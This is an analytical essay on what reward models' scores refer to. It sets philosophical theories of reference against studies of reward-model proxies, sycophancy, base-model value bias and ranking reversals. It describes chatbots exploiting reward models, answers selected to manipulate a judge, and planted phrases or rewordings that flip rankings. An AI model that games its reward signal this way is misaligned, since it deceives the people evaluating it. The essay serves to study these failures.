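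What an honesty model is about depends almost entirely on this choice. Raters who believe an invented trial are in Pat's position with A, B and C, but they make the error far more often. The only property all the winning answers share may be that a rater chose them, in which case the scores are about the rating. The raters might have meant to reward honesty, but other people's intentions could count too. In the InstructGPT project, for example, the developers' priorities differed from those that guided the raters' choices.

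Another choice concerns the scoring function. Let L be the probability that SmartCredit gives to a borrower's being high risk, and let A be 1 if the label says "high risk" and 0 if it says "low risk". Two common penalties, each averaged over all the cases, are

Brier score: (L − A)²

Log-loss: −[A log L + (1 − A) log(1 − L)]

Reward models usually train on log-loss, which punishes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a model lowers the probability that a borrower is high risk from 0.01 to 0.001, and the borrower is labelled high risk, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2%, while the log-loss rises by 50%. Cappelen and Dever consider the view that a network is anchored to the simplest property that reliably gives a low penalty. They suppose that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. Its output might then be about high risk if we measure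 fit by the Brier score, but about being either high risk or a bitcoin speculator if we use log-loss. By the same reasoning, the output of an honesty model that made confident mistakes about medicine could be about being either honest or medical.

This view depends heavily on what "simplest" means. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about program length suggests that the simplest candidate need not be the one we intended, unless some properties are easier to refer to than others (an idea known as reference magnetism).

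Training also continues after a model's categories are first tied to their targets. Cappelen and Dever describe a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories as new cases arrive, until it disagrees with many of its original labels. The detector may have become better than its makers at finding cancer, it may have found a medically sounder category that only partly overlaps with what we call cancer, or it may have drifted to a useless pattern in blood chemistry. They think many such questions have no answer yet and will depend on how people decide to talk about these systems. A developer who retrains an honesty model on new comparisons faces the same uncertainty, and the causal account alone does not resolve it.

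### Selected functions

According to teleosemantic theories, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking. On the usual account of functions, a heart has the function of pumping blood because that is why natural selection preserved hearts. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin even if it cannot secrete any. Similarly, a state can be about something it fails to track, because it still has the function of tracking it.

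The standard test case is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Suppose that in its pond all flies are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pointed out that if it was useful for the frog's ancestors to snap at flies, it was equally useful for them to snap at small, dark, moving things. Now suppose the frog snaps at a black dot that an experimenter slides past it. Its visual signal is wrong if it is about flies, but right if it is about small, dark, moving things. The history of selection seems to fit both descriptions of the signal.

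A similar problem arises with near and distant causes. The fly reflects light, the light forms an image on the frog's retina, and the image sets off the signal. The frog can detect the fly only through the light, so selection for detecting the fly was also selection for detecting the light. Fred Dretske illustrated this problem with bacteria that die in oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which steer them along the earth's magnetic field into the oxygen-free mud on the ocean floor. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. We could say that their magnets misrepresented where the safe mud was or correctly indicated the local magnetic north.

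Training a reward model involves a similar causal chain. An honest answer leads a rater to believe it is honest, the belief leads the rater to choose it, and training uses that choice as a label to adjust the network. Honesty can therefore affect training only through the rater's belief and choice. Honesty is the distant cause of the network's adjustments, the belief is the middle cause, and the label is the near cause.

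Defenders of teleosemantics have answers to the frog problem, but they disagree about what the frog's signal represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander's solution discounts a near cause if selection favored responding to it only as a means of responding to the distant one. Frogs respond to light in order to respond to the object in front of them. But Neander also holds that a visual system can represent only what it is causally sensitive to. A frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutrition or biological species, so on her view its signal is about something small, dark and moving. She meant this as a theory of perception. If we extended it to a reward model, the scores would probably be about features of the text, such as cautious wording, because the network processes the answer but cannot check whether the trial took place.

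Ruth Millikan looks instead at the system that uses the signal. The frog's tongue-darting mechanism survived because it fed frogs, and it feeds them only when the signal coincides with food, so the signal is about food. A reward model's signal is used by the process that trains the chatbot. If a company keeps the reward models whose chatbots please customers, Millikan's approach suggests that the signal is about how pleasing an answer is. It suggests that the signal is about honesty if the company employs people to check citations and discards reward models whose chatbots invent them.

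The reward model also differs from the frog in what it is selected for. A frog that snaps at a black dot gets nothing to eat, so evolution rewards catching flies, not just detecting things that look like them. Reward-model training rewards agreement with the rater. Suppose an invented trial fools the rater into preferring the answer that contains it over the honest answer. A network that scores the invented answer higher then receives a smaller penalty than one that scores the honest answer higher. Training therefore favors matching the rating whenever the rating and honesty conflict. Honesty can be the selected target only if someone outside the training loop selects for it.

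Dretske suggested that a creature's states can be about a distant thing if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of immediate causes accounts for what it tracks. A developer could imitate this by adding labels from fact-checkers and clinical trial registries, so that the labels have little in common except honesty. Philosophers dispute whether this solves the problem. Someone could still say that the reward model's scores are about whatever the label sources approve.

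Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics!* offers a version of teleosemantics that doesn't rely on biology. On his account, a symbol means whatever it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". This explains why a map is about a city and not the reverse, even though each carries the same amount of information about the other. The mapmaker changed the map to fit the city. By this standard, a reward model's scores seem to be about raters' choices, since training changed the scores to fit those choices.

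Demski also distinguishes statements that a speaker selects for accuracy from those selected for their effect on the listener's beliefs. The second kind can be manipulative. Reinforcement learning on a reward model selects a chatbot's answers for their effect on a judge, so it favors accuracy only as far as the judge rewards it. Demski connects this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to output information it contains but leaves out of its answers. He suggests that for this purpose the raw information in the network may matter more than what anyone optimized it for.

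Philosophers disagree about whether training can confer functions. According to a 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, several think it can, including Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière, and Goldstein and Levinstein. On their view, supervised learning and reinforcement learning select internal states for carrying information, much as evolution does. The paper replies that AI systems are artifacts, so we should identify their functions by looking at what people use them for. It proposes that a system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if its training only rewarded it for predicting the next word.

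The paper argues that a part of a network can have a function even if engineers don't know what the part does and so can't intend anything for it. Its function is whatever it does that helps the system with its intended task. The paper's example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but on this view the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

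On this account, if developers use a reward model to score honesty, then scoring honesty is the function of the model as a whole, and a high score for an invented trial is a failure. Its parts may have a different function. If the network does its job mostly by detecting cautious wording, then that is the function of its parts, and none of them needs to have the function of detecting honesty.

The paper's main argument against appealing to training history is that researchers who study networks' internals want to explain how well a model does its current tasks. But they also want to predict failures in new situations, and knowing what the training rewarded helps a great deal with that.

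### Intentions and inherited words

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also bases meaning on what designers intend. In one of its examples, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account. If their bank's computer sends a message "for SAMUEL", nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but the name still refers to whichever of them filled in the form. A thermostat that displays 70.3°F likewise states a truth about the room, because its designers built it to do so. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers to questions.

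The essay is partly a reply to Steffen Koch, who argues that a language model inherits the reference of its names from the people who wrote its training data, much as you inherit the reference of "Einstein" from people who used the name before you. The essay objects that training uses those texts as data about which words follow which, not as sentences about anyone, just as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books.

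This comparison seems too weak. The essay itself claims that a network trained on enough text learns something like a theory of meaning, which counting the word "and" could not provide. Some of its evidence comes from asking ChatGPT how it works, and ChatGPT's answers mostly repeat what people have published about such systems.

Many writers reject both accounts, arguing that language models are "stochastic parrots" that string words together according to their probabilities, and that we read meaning into the results. A reward model is even easier to doubt, because it outputs a number, so there is no word from which it could inherit a meaning. A reward model that wrote "this answer is honest" before giving its grade would at least have used the word "honest".

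Cappelen and Dever discuss a more moderate kind of scepticism, which they hope its defenders will develop further. We could treat a detector's output as evidence without supposing that it is about anything. If a network reliably gives a certain output for photographs of stop signs, that output is good evidence of a stop sign, and we need not ask what it means. This approach suits reward models quite well, because a developer can measure how often the scores agree with honesty, with raters' beliefs and with ratings, and publish all three figures without deciding which of these things the scores are about.

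By contrast, if designers' intentions alone determined what a reward model is about, an untrained network would be about honesty as soon as its developers called it an honesty model. The essay avoids this by requiring the intention to succeed, but it does not specify how much success is enough. For example, a model that scores answers for caution succeeds on most of the training data but fails on blunt truths.

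### What interpreters stand to learn

Cappelen and Dever do not think one theory of reference has to cover every case. They use Kripke's approach for "high risk" and draw on other theories to explain how SmartCredit refers to Lucie. They therefore need a rule for filling in the details, and they adapt one from Timothy Williamson. In his example, Alex wrongly believes that he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and says that she has three traits. She has none of them, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, has all three. If we interpreted Alex so as to make as many of his beliefs true as possible, we would have to say he was talking about Ceres. Williamson proposes that we instead interpret him so as to give him the most knowledge. On that rule Alex means Bea, because he can see that she is in front of him.

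Cappelen and Dever change the rule so that it maximizes the knowledge of the people who interpret the system, since we build AI systems to increase our own knowledge. This makes meaning depend on what users need. Suppose a network reports on the American economy but gradually comes to rely mostly on data from California. Its reports now fit California better but still fit the whole country fairly well. Whether "the outlook is good" is about California or the United States then depends partly on whether users care more about precision or coverage.

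Under this rule, the honesty model's scores are about honesty as long as treating them that way gives users knowledge of which answers are honest. If the scores mostly reflect what persuades raters, users would learn more by treating them as predictions of what raters will believe. The rule has the advantage of tying meaning to reliability, which developers can measure. But as a chatbot learns to exploit the reward model, the scores become worse evidence of honesty while remaining good evidence of raters' beliefs. The rule may then imply that the scores are now about raters' beliefs, which is awkward because what looked like a growing number of mistakes about honesty would count as correct predictions.

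In their later paper *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) consider whether a system's outputs could be about something that people have no concept of. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. A network searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and other data, and identifies a crucial factor that it finds in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be something we could name, such as an unfamiliar parasite, or it may fit none of our categories. They add that this is possible even if the system's output is in English, since "Lucie is high risk" might not mean what we would mean by those words.

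They claim only that alien contents are possible, and think we could still find ways to communicate. People might find a human concept that is close enough, or adopt the new category and name it. For the honesty model, an alien content would be a fourth candidate. The model's scores might depend on a mixture of accuracy, caution, length and the look of the citations, in proportions that match no existing word.

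An example from Cappelen and Dever's earlier book helps explain why this candidate is tempting. Suppose a bank trains a network only on whether its decisions improve the bank's finances. We could say that the network's approval of a loan means "this loan will improve the bank's finances". But if a human adviser gave that as his method for choosing loans, we would think he was withholding his method, because he has told us why he looks for certain features but not what they are. Similarly, "an answer raters will choose" describes what the training rewarded but may not describe what the network detects.

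### Does the answer affect what the system does?

All the theories above make the subject of a score depend on something besides the number itself, such as where the labels came from, what the designers wanted or what users can learn. But reinforcement learning uses only the number. Suppose a reward model has learned from raters who were easy to fool, and it scores the answer with the invented trial above the honest one. The reward model has made a mistake if its scores are about honesty, but not if they are about what raters believe. Either way, training on those scores will shift the chatbot towards the invented answer by the same amount.

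A theory of reference can change which of a reward model's scores count as errors, but it cannot correct them. Donald Davidson's Swampman is a more extreme example. Swampman is an exact physical copy of Davidson who comes into existence by accident. On many versions of teleosemantics, his thoughts are not about anything because he has no evolutionary history, but he still moves and speaks as Davidson would. Similarly, an accidental copy of a reward model would have no training history or designers, but a chatbot trained on its scores would turn out the same as one trained on the original's.

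Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu, an imaginary species, shows how a favorable theory of meaning can mislead us. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favors the mutation only because it helps the kimu avoid snorf. Millikan's theory therefore implies that their inner signal is about places with fewer snorf, and she accepts this reading. But if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will run to join them, so anyone who predicted their behavior from the meaning the theory assigns to the signal would be wrong.

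A reward model's training history does affect its behaviour, because it produced the network's weights. A developer who knows that the raters were easy to fool can therefore predict high scores for invented trials. But this prediction comes from knowing how the training worked, and the developer can make it without deciding whether the scores are about honesty.

Nobody can correct a model without a standard for what counts as an error. Cappelen and Dever describe a programmer who trains a network to predict which loans will default, then retrains it to reduce the money the bank loses. The bank's profits rise, but the network's answers are now worse at predicting which loans will default. If its "yes" still means "safe from default", it has become less accurate. If it now means "safe from costly default", it may be just as accurate as before. Someone who looked only at the outputs could not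 tell which it means, and so could not tell whether the network needs fixing.

This reply is right that correction needs a standard, but the standard does not have to come from what the network's outputs are about. Developers can say that they wanted honesty, observe that the scores do not match it, and try to fix the scores without deciding what they were about before. But the developers' own word "honest" must be about honesty rather than whatever their raters accept, or they would have no grounds for overruling the raters.

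The data developers need also depends on which standard they choose. If they only want to predict ratings, a high score for an answer that cites an invented trial needs no correction. If they want to predict which answers raters believe are honest, they can ask about honesty separately, so that a rater who thinks a reassuring answer is dishonest can say so. If they want the reward model to score honesty itself, they need raters with time to look up the trial.

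## Can similarities in the world itself settle the target?

When developers overrule a rater's verdict on an invented trial, they rely on their own word "honest" referring to honesty. Causal history, selection, designers' intentions and interpreters' interests are all facts about how people make and use a word or a model. In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis suggested that what a word refers to also depends partly on the things it might be about. If several candidates fit people's use of a word equally well, he proposed, the word refers to the most natural one. Gold, for example, is a real kind of stuff, so it is more natural than "gold or pyrite", which lumps two unrelated minerals together. Philosophers call this reference magnetism, because on this view natural properties attract words.

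### Lewis's measure of naturalness

Lewis was answering an argument by Hilary Putnam. If an interpretation of English only has to make the sentences people accept true, it can give words the wrong referents. *Dasgupta's Detonation* (Sider 2022) gives the example "All cows are mammals", which stays true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" refers to a set that includes all of them. With enough care, one can extend this reinterpretation so that every sentence people accept stays true. Requiring a word to have the right causal link to its referent doesn't help, Putnam replied, because this only adds another sentence, whose words are as open to reinterpretation as the rest.

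The candidate targets will always include odd ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis held that for any set of actual or possible things, however arbitrary, there is a property that exactly those things have.

David Lewis, in *New Work*, replied that the missing constraint concerns the referent. Putnam cannot reinterpret it, because it is not something speakers say or think. Lewis compares a cat called Bruce with a cat-shaped chunk of mixed matter that is always a few steps behind him. Density and chemistry change abruptly at Bruce's edges but not at the chunk's, so Bruce is a much better candidate for a name. Some properties are likewise better candidates than others. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis grants that people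 can refer to grue, but other things being equal, an interpretation that assigns it to a word is worse than one that assigns blue.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, sets out how Lewis measured naturalness. The perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as charge. The naturalness of any other property depends on the length of its shortest definition in those terms, which one could measure by counting connectives such as "and" and "not". If positive charge and a mass of 1 kg are both perfectly natural, the property of having both takes one connective to define, so it scores 1. A higher score means a less natural property. Williams suggests scoring an interpretation of a whole language by adding up the scores of everything it assigns to the words. The winning interpretation is the one that best combines a low total with a good fit with usage.

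The same idea favors plus over quus. If S(y) is the next number after y, two clauses define addition:

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y)

The obvious definition of quus needs both of these clauses, as well as a test for whether both numbers are below 57 and an instruction to give 5 if they aren't. Past sums fit both functions, so Lewis's rule selects the one with the shorter definition. This rule is supposed to be part of what makes it true that someone meant plus, whereas Kripke's sceptic could dismiss a learner's preference for simple hypotheses as just a way of guessing what they meant.

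### Williams's objection

The shortest obvious definition of quus contains the definition of plus. *Eligibility and Inscrutability* (Williams 2007) starts from the observation that many of Putnam's absurd interpretations have the same weakness. If we swap London with Sydney and adjust every other word to compensate, each new definition is the old one with the swap added. A definition of n symbols therefore grows to at least n + 1, unless a shorter equivalent happens to exist. But Williams also finds an absurd interpretation that isn't built from the normal one.

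If the platitudes that a community accepts are consistent and do not require infinitely many things to exist, a theorem by the logician Leon Henkin guarantees that some interpretation makes them all true, and the things in that interpretation can be numbers. For example, if the only platitudes are "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog", we can let the world consist of 0 and 1 and let "dog" apply to 0. A full language needs many more numbers, but we can still write out which numbers each word applies to, in a complete list with m connectives.

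The normal interpretation must define "dog" in terms of fundamental physics, and the length of that definition depends on how many layers of particles there are. Williams imagines a world that matches ours from quarks upwards, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles. The definition of "dog" is longer there, and longer still if those particles have parts of their own. The inhabitants would notice no difference, so they accept the same platitudes, and the list of numbers still takes m connectives. With enough layers, the normal interpretation takes more than m connectives. Lewis's rule then selects the list of numbers, and the names that people in this world give each other do not refer to people. Williams calls such worlds Pythagorean.

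Putnam's argument threatened to leave reference unsettled, but here the rule settles it on the wrong things. Our own world may not be Pythagorean, but it is hard to believe that the meaning of "dog" depends on whether quarks have parts. The objection assumes, though, that interpretation starts from platitudes. Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Lewis on magnetism* that this was never Lewis's considered view. Lewis's older theory of language started from conventions about when to say a sentence.

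In his 2011 paper, Williams considers three repairs. We could count some properties from biology or geology as perfectly natural, which would shorten the definitions, but we would still have to define shoes and verbs. We could treat "more natural than" as a basic fact that needs no definition, but then whole interpretations may be impossible to rank. With three words and three interpretations, the first interpretation can be more natural than the second on two words, the second more natural than the third on two, and the third more natural than the first on two. Or we could measure length in an ordinary language such as English, but this would favor whatever English has words for. If French speakers used "vert" for a slightly bluer range of colors than "green", the rule would wrongly favor interpreting "vert" as green.

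The third repair resembles what happens in a neural network, which also has a vocabulary of sorts in the features it already detects. A concept that is simple in that vocabulary may be complicated in any other. Tone may be simple for a language model just because so much of its training text conveys tone.

### Does naturalness override what speakers think?

Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, doubts that naturalness helps determine reference independently of what speakers think and care about. "Gold" refers only to the element, not to the element together with fool's gold, but informed speakers also judge that it does. The simplest explanation is that they use "gold" as a word for a natural kind. Naturalness seems to constrain "Canberra" much less, which fits how people think about cities. If naturalness could override informed and reflective judgements, "Europe"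 might refer to a neat rectangle, and everyone would be wrong about its borders. Chalmers accepts that something beyond speakers' theories has to fix reference, but he thinks naturalness matters mainly because speakers care about it.

Shamik Dasgupta asks why anyone should care. Sider illustrates the challenge with invented "shmatural" properties, which include grue, and "shmeference", which favors shmatural properties just as reference favors natural ones. Someone who values reference over shmeference needs a reason. One reply is that shmeference changes the subject, because we asked about reference. Sider thinks a reply of this kind is needed eventually, but that a defender must first explain why the preference isn't an arbitrary choice about words. He compares such a choice to deciding whether an "appletini" is a martini. There may be a correct answer in current English, but we could easily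 have used the word differently without missing anything.

For words like "good", it matters a great deal whether they behave like "gold" or like "martini".

### Moral Twin Earth

Causal theories of reference look promising for moral words. The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it, much as H2O regulates our use of "water". People could then be badly wrong about what is good and gradually learn more, as they did about water.

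In *Troubles on Moral Twin Earth* (1992), Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's thought experiment to test this. Suppose that the properties a consequentialist theory describes influence how we use "good" and "right", so what matters in the end is how well things turn out. People on Moral Twin Earth use the same words to evaluate actions and decide what to do, but different properties, those that a theory of duties describes, influence their use. Horgan and Timmons attribute the difference to psychology, since people there feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do.

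Suppose a doctor tells a dying patient a comforting lie. A visitor from Earth says this was right, and a local says it was wrong. On the causal theory, each uses "right" for a different property, so both can be speaking truly. The visitor should conclude that the local word has a different meaning, just as a chemist would after finding that the local "water" is XYZ. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly the wrong result. The two seem to disagree about whether the doctor should have lied, and they would go on arguing even after learning what influences each other's use of the word.

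A causal theory could have the unwelcome result that two communities don't really disagree about morality if they differ enough. The same would apply to two companies whose raters respond to different properties. Suppose one company's reward model scores the comforting lie high and the other's scores it low. If the causal theory is right about both, neither model is mistaken about what is good.

A defender of the causal theory can deny that the disagreement requires a shared meaning. The doctor has to do one thing or the other, so the visitor and the local could disagree about what to do even if their words differ in meaning. This reply explains why they keep arguing, but the defender then gives up the idea that one of them is saying something false about rightness.

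*Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem* (Dunaway and McPherson, 2016) offers a way to keep that idea. If one moral property is much more natural than its rivals, it can attract the word "right" on both planets, even though their speakers use the word differently. The visitor and the local then mean the same thing by "right", so when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

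The answer relies on the demanding premise that some moral property is natural enough. With plus and quus, past usage fits both candidates, so naturalness only has to break a tie. On Moral Twin Earth, each community's usage fits its own property better, so naturalness must outweigh the usage of at least one community. If the people there would stand by their judgements after full reflection, this is the kind of override that Chalmers rejects. Lewis's own measure of naturalness also gives little support, because a definition of happiness or duty in terms of charge and mass would be enormously long, and nobody knows which would be longer. A moral realist can say that moral properties are natural in some other sense, perhaps because they help explain things at their own level. This extends the first of Williams's repairs to ethics, and it needs its own argument.

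Even if the premise is true, settling what "honest" refers to does not change a reward model's scores. Naturalness helps a developer only if it affects what learners learn.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), holds that a wide range of learners will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts because the world itself makes some summaries useful. The molecules in a balloon have countless positions and speeds, but almost all of that detail is lost before it affects anything far away, leaving a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any system that has to predict distant effects with little computation benefits from tracking those quantities, whether it is a person, an alien or a neural network.

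Wentworth and David Lorell have since turned this into mathematics about latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers and never observes directly. They develop it in *Natural Latents* (2025). The central argument is short in the exact case. Take two pieces of data, X1 and X2, and suppose that a quantity N can be worked out from either one alone:

N = f(X1) = g(X2)

Suppose that another learner explains the data with its own latent variable M, and that X1 and X2 are independent given M. Then f(X1) and g(X2) are also independent given M, yet they are always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so M determines their shared value, N. The second learner's explanation therefore contains N, even if nobody designed it to.

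A biased coin comes close to this. We can estimate the bias quite accurately from either half of a very long series of tosses, and once we know the bias, seeing one half doesn't help us predict the other. Two learners who explain the tosses in this way must both represent the bias, though one may represent it as a probability and the other as a ratio of heads to tails.

For values, the result depends on what the pieces of data are. Let X1 and X2 be the verdicts of two groups of raters who are all fooled by invented clinical trials. We can infer from either group's verdicts how honest an answer looks to people like them, but the theorem gives no reason to expect learners to recover honesty itself. Adding a clinical trial registry to the data would change this, because it carries information about whether a trial took place. So a natural abstraction can differ from the intended target, because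 a weakness that people share is the sort of stable pattern that different learners should find.

### Evidence on convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues tested a broader version of the idea by comparing the internal representations of vision models and language models, using pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and measured how much the two lists of neighbors overlap. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models, although neither kind of model had learned from the other's kind of data. But the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which for lists of ten would mean between one and two items in common. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is strong agreement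 with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

The strongest positive result from 2025 is in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, by Jha, Zhang and colleagues. They trained a translator to convert one text model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent passages, into another's. They trained it without any passage embedded by both models. Its translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. In the best cases, the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error. This would be impossible if the two models arranged passages in unrelated ways. But the models learned from similar human text, so some of the agreement may come from the text instead of the world it describes.

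Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give the most direct reason for caution in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that making networks wider or deeper can raise common similarity scores without any real increase in agreement. When they corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what scores would arise by chance, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared. Agreement about which items are close neighbors remained, but agreement about the distances between them did not.

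This does not fully settle the target of a value concept. Two networks might both place an answer citing a real trial near other well-sourced answers, but separate honest answers from misleading ones at different points. None of the three studies tested whether networks converge on honesty or fairness. A network that represents honesty may also represent what people find convincing, so a reward model trained from it could use either.

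### Honesty or approval?

A learner that favors simple concepts may not find honesty, because honesty may not be the simplest concept that fits the ratings. The argument about quus gives some reason to think it is simpler than rivals that build on it. "What raters believe is honest", for example, looks longer because it contains the word "honest" and adds something about raters. But "what raters approve" and "confident wording with a citation" don't contain the word, and, as with Williams's numbers, we have no general reason to expect such rivals to be longer. For a network, a rival like the second may be shorter, because confident wording is there in the text.

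Simplicity also trades off against fit. One standard way to combine them, the minimum description length principle, chooses the concept with the shortest total length of its description and a record of its errors. The length of the error record is the log-loss that reward models train on, measured in bits, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Suppose raters choose the honest answer in 90% of 10,000 comparisons, and in most of the exceptions they believe an invented trial. A model of honesty that gives each honest answer a 90% chance has a loss of 0.469 bits per comparison, or 4,690 bits in all. A model of approval that predicts 97% of the choices correctly, and gives each prediction a 97% chance, has a loss of about 0.194 bits per comparison, or 1,944 bits in all. The honesty model has the lower total of description length and loss only if its description is at least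 2,746 bits shorter than the approval model's. With 100,000 comparisons of the same kind, it would have to be about 27,460 bits shorter.

Collecting more ratings from the same raters therefore weakens the case for honesty, because its advantage in simplicity, if it has one, stays fixed while the total penalty for its errors grows. Better ratings have the opposite effect. If the raters looked up every trial and chose the honest answer 97% of the time, the two models would fit equally well, and only then would the choice between them depend on which has the shorter description.

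## What do trained reward models respond to when the context changes?

Developers can't determine from theory alone whether a particular reward model will track honesty or approval, but experiments can help. Researchers train a reward model, change the kind of answer it scores, and check whether it still ranks answers correctly. They usually find that the scores depend on both what the raters cared about and features that happened to go along with it.

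### How a proxy feature gets in

A thorough answer takes more words than a careless one, so raters who choose thorough answers mostly choose long ones. The answers they prefer can also tend to be warmer or to agree with the user's opinion. Training increases the influence of any feature that helps predict the raters' choices, so the reward model ends up rewarding length and warmth as well as whatever the raters had in mind. More comparisons of the same kind won't separate these features from what the raters wanted, just as they wouldn't separate honesty from tone in the earlier two-feature example.

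Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw this as a causal graph, in which each arrow means that one thing affects the next:

prompt and answer → causal factors → score

prompt and answer → non-causal factors → score

The causal factors are the features that human judgements depend on, such as whether the solution to a maths problem is correct, while the non-causal factors are features like length. The reward model can detect both in the text, so both can affect the score. The aim is to stop the non-causal factors from affecting it. Changing only the length of an answer would then leave its score the same, a property that Yang and colleagues call causal invariance.

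In the graph, a feature is causal if it affects the raters. If a rater chooses an answer because it is long, then length is causal and nothing in the graph justifies removing it. So even a reward model that met this standard perfectly would track the raters' approval rather than honesty.

Yang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model picks up a proxy feature by adding one to a set of human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. If they chose the answers independently, only the winner has the phrase in 64% of pairs and only the loser has it in 4%. A model that picked the answer with the phrase in those pairs and guessed in the other 32% would be right 80% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the unaltered comparisons was right on only 70.6% of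 test pairs from the same source, so the phrase predicted the winner better than the content did.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on pairs where the planted opening phrase was equally common among winning and losing responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the altered data was 59.2% accurate, 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase. They describe this as a test of sycophancy, but the phrase doesn't agree with anything the user believes, so the experiment provides little evidence about flattery. It does show that a reward model can learn to respond to a meaningless opening.

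### What the base model contributes

When several features predict the raters' choices, a reward model's starting point helps determine which one it uses. Developers build reward models from language models that have already learned a great deal from ordinary text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how this earlier training affects reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same comparisons, starting from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave them to versions of "Freedom".

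The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Christian and colleagues used psychologists' lists of words for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and lower when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The Gemma models' top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama models also ranked words about fairness and authority higher on the positive questions, while the Gemma models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

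The language models themselves show the same difference before anyone turns them into reward models. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used the formula for the best chatbot under the usual penalty. If training on a reward r turns a starting model π_ref into π, then solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + f(x)

We can therefore treat Llama as if it were Gemma after further training and calculate the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. When the researchers gave less weight to words that neither model would ever use, the highest-scoring word was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting mark, was "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

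Training on human comparisons reduces the difference but may not remove it. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. With roughly 100,000 comparisons, the difference between Llama and Gemma had mostly gone, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another team's reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

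The question has no correct answer, so "love" isn't a mistake. The result matters because two developers could use the same ratings and training procedure and still get reward models with different values. Where the comparisons provide little information, the reward model's values come from its base model. Most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine word fragments.

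### Rewording the same answers

A change of context can be as small as a change of wording. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking without changing what the answers said. In one test, they found the five word fragments in each answer that most affected its score and asked GPT-4o to reword those parts, repeating this up to 15 times or until the ranking reversed. In another, they added a warning to the better answer ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one ("This response is helpful and safe"), trying up to five such pairs of phrases.

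| Reward model | Test pairs | Ranked correctly at first | Of these, reversed by rewording | Of these, reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama | Harmlessness | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen | Harmlessness | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver | Harmlessness | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork, built on Llama | Truthfulness | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
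| Skywork, built on Qwen | Truthfulness | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver | Truthfulness | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

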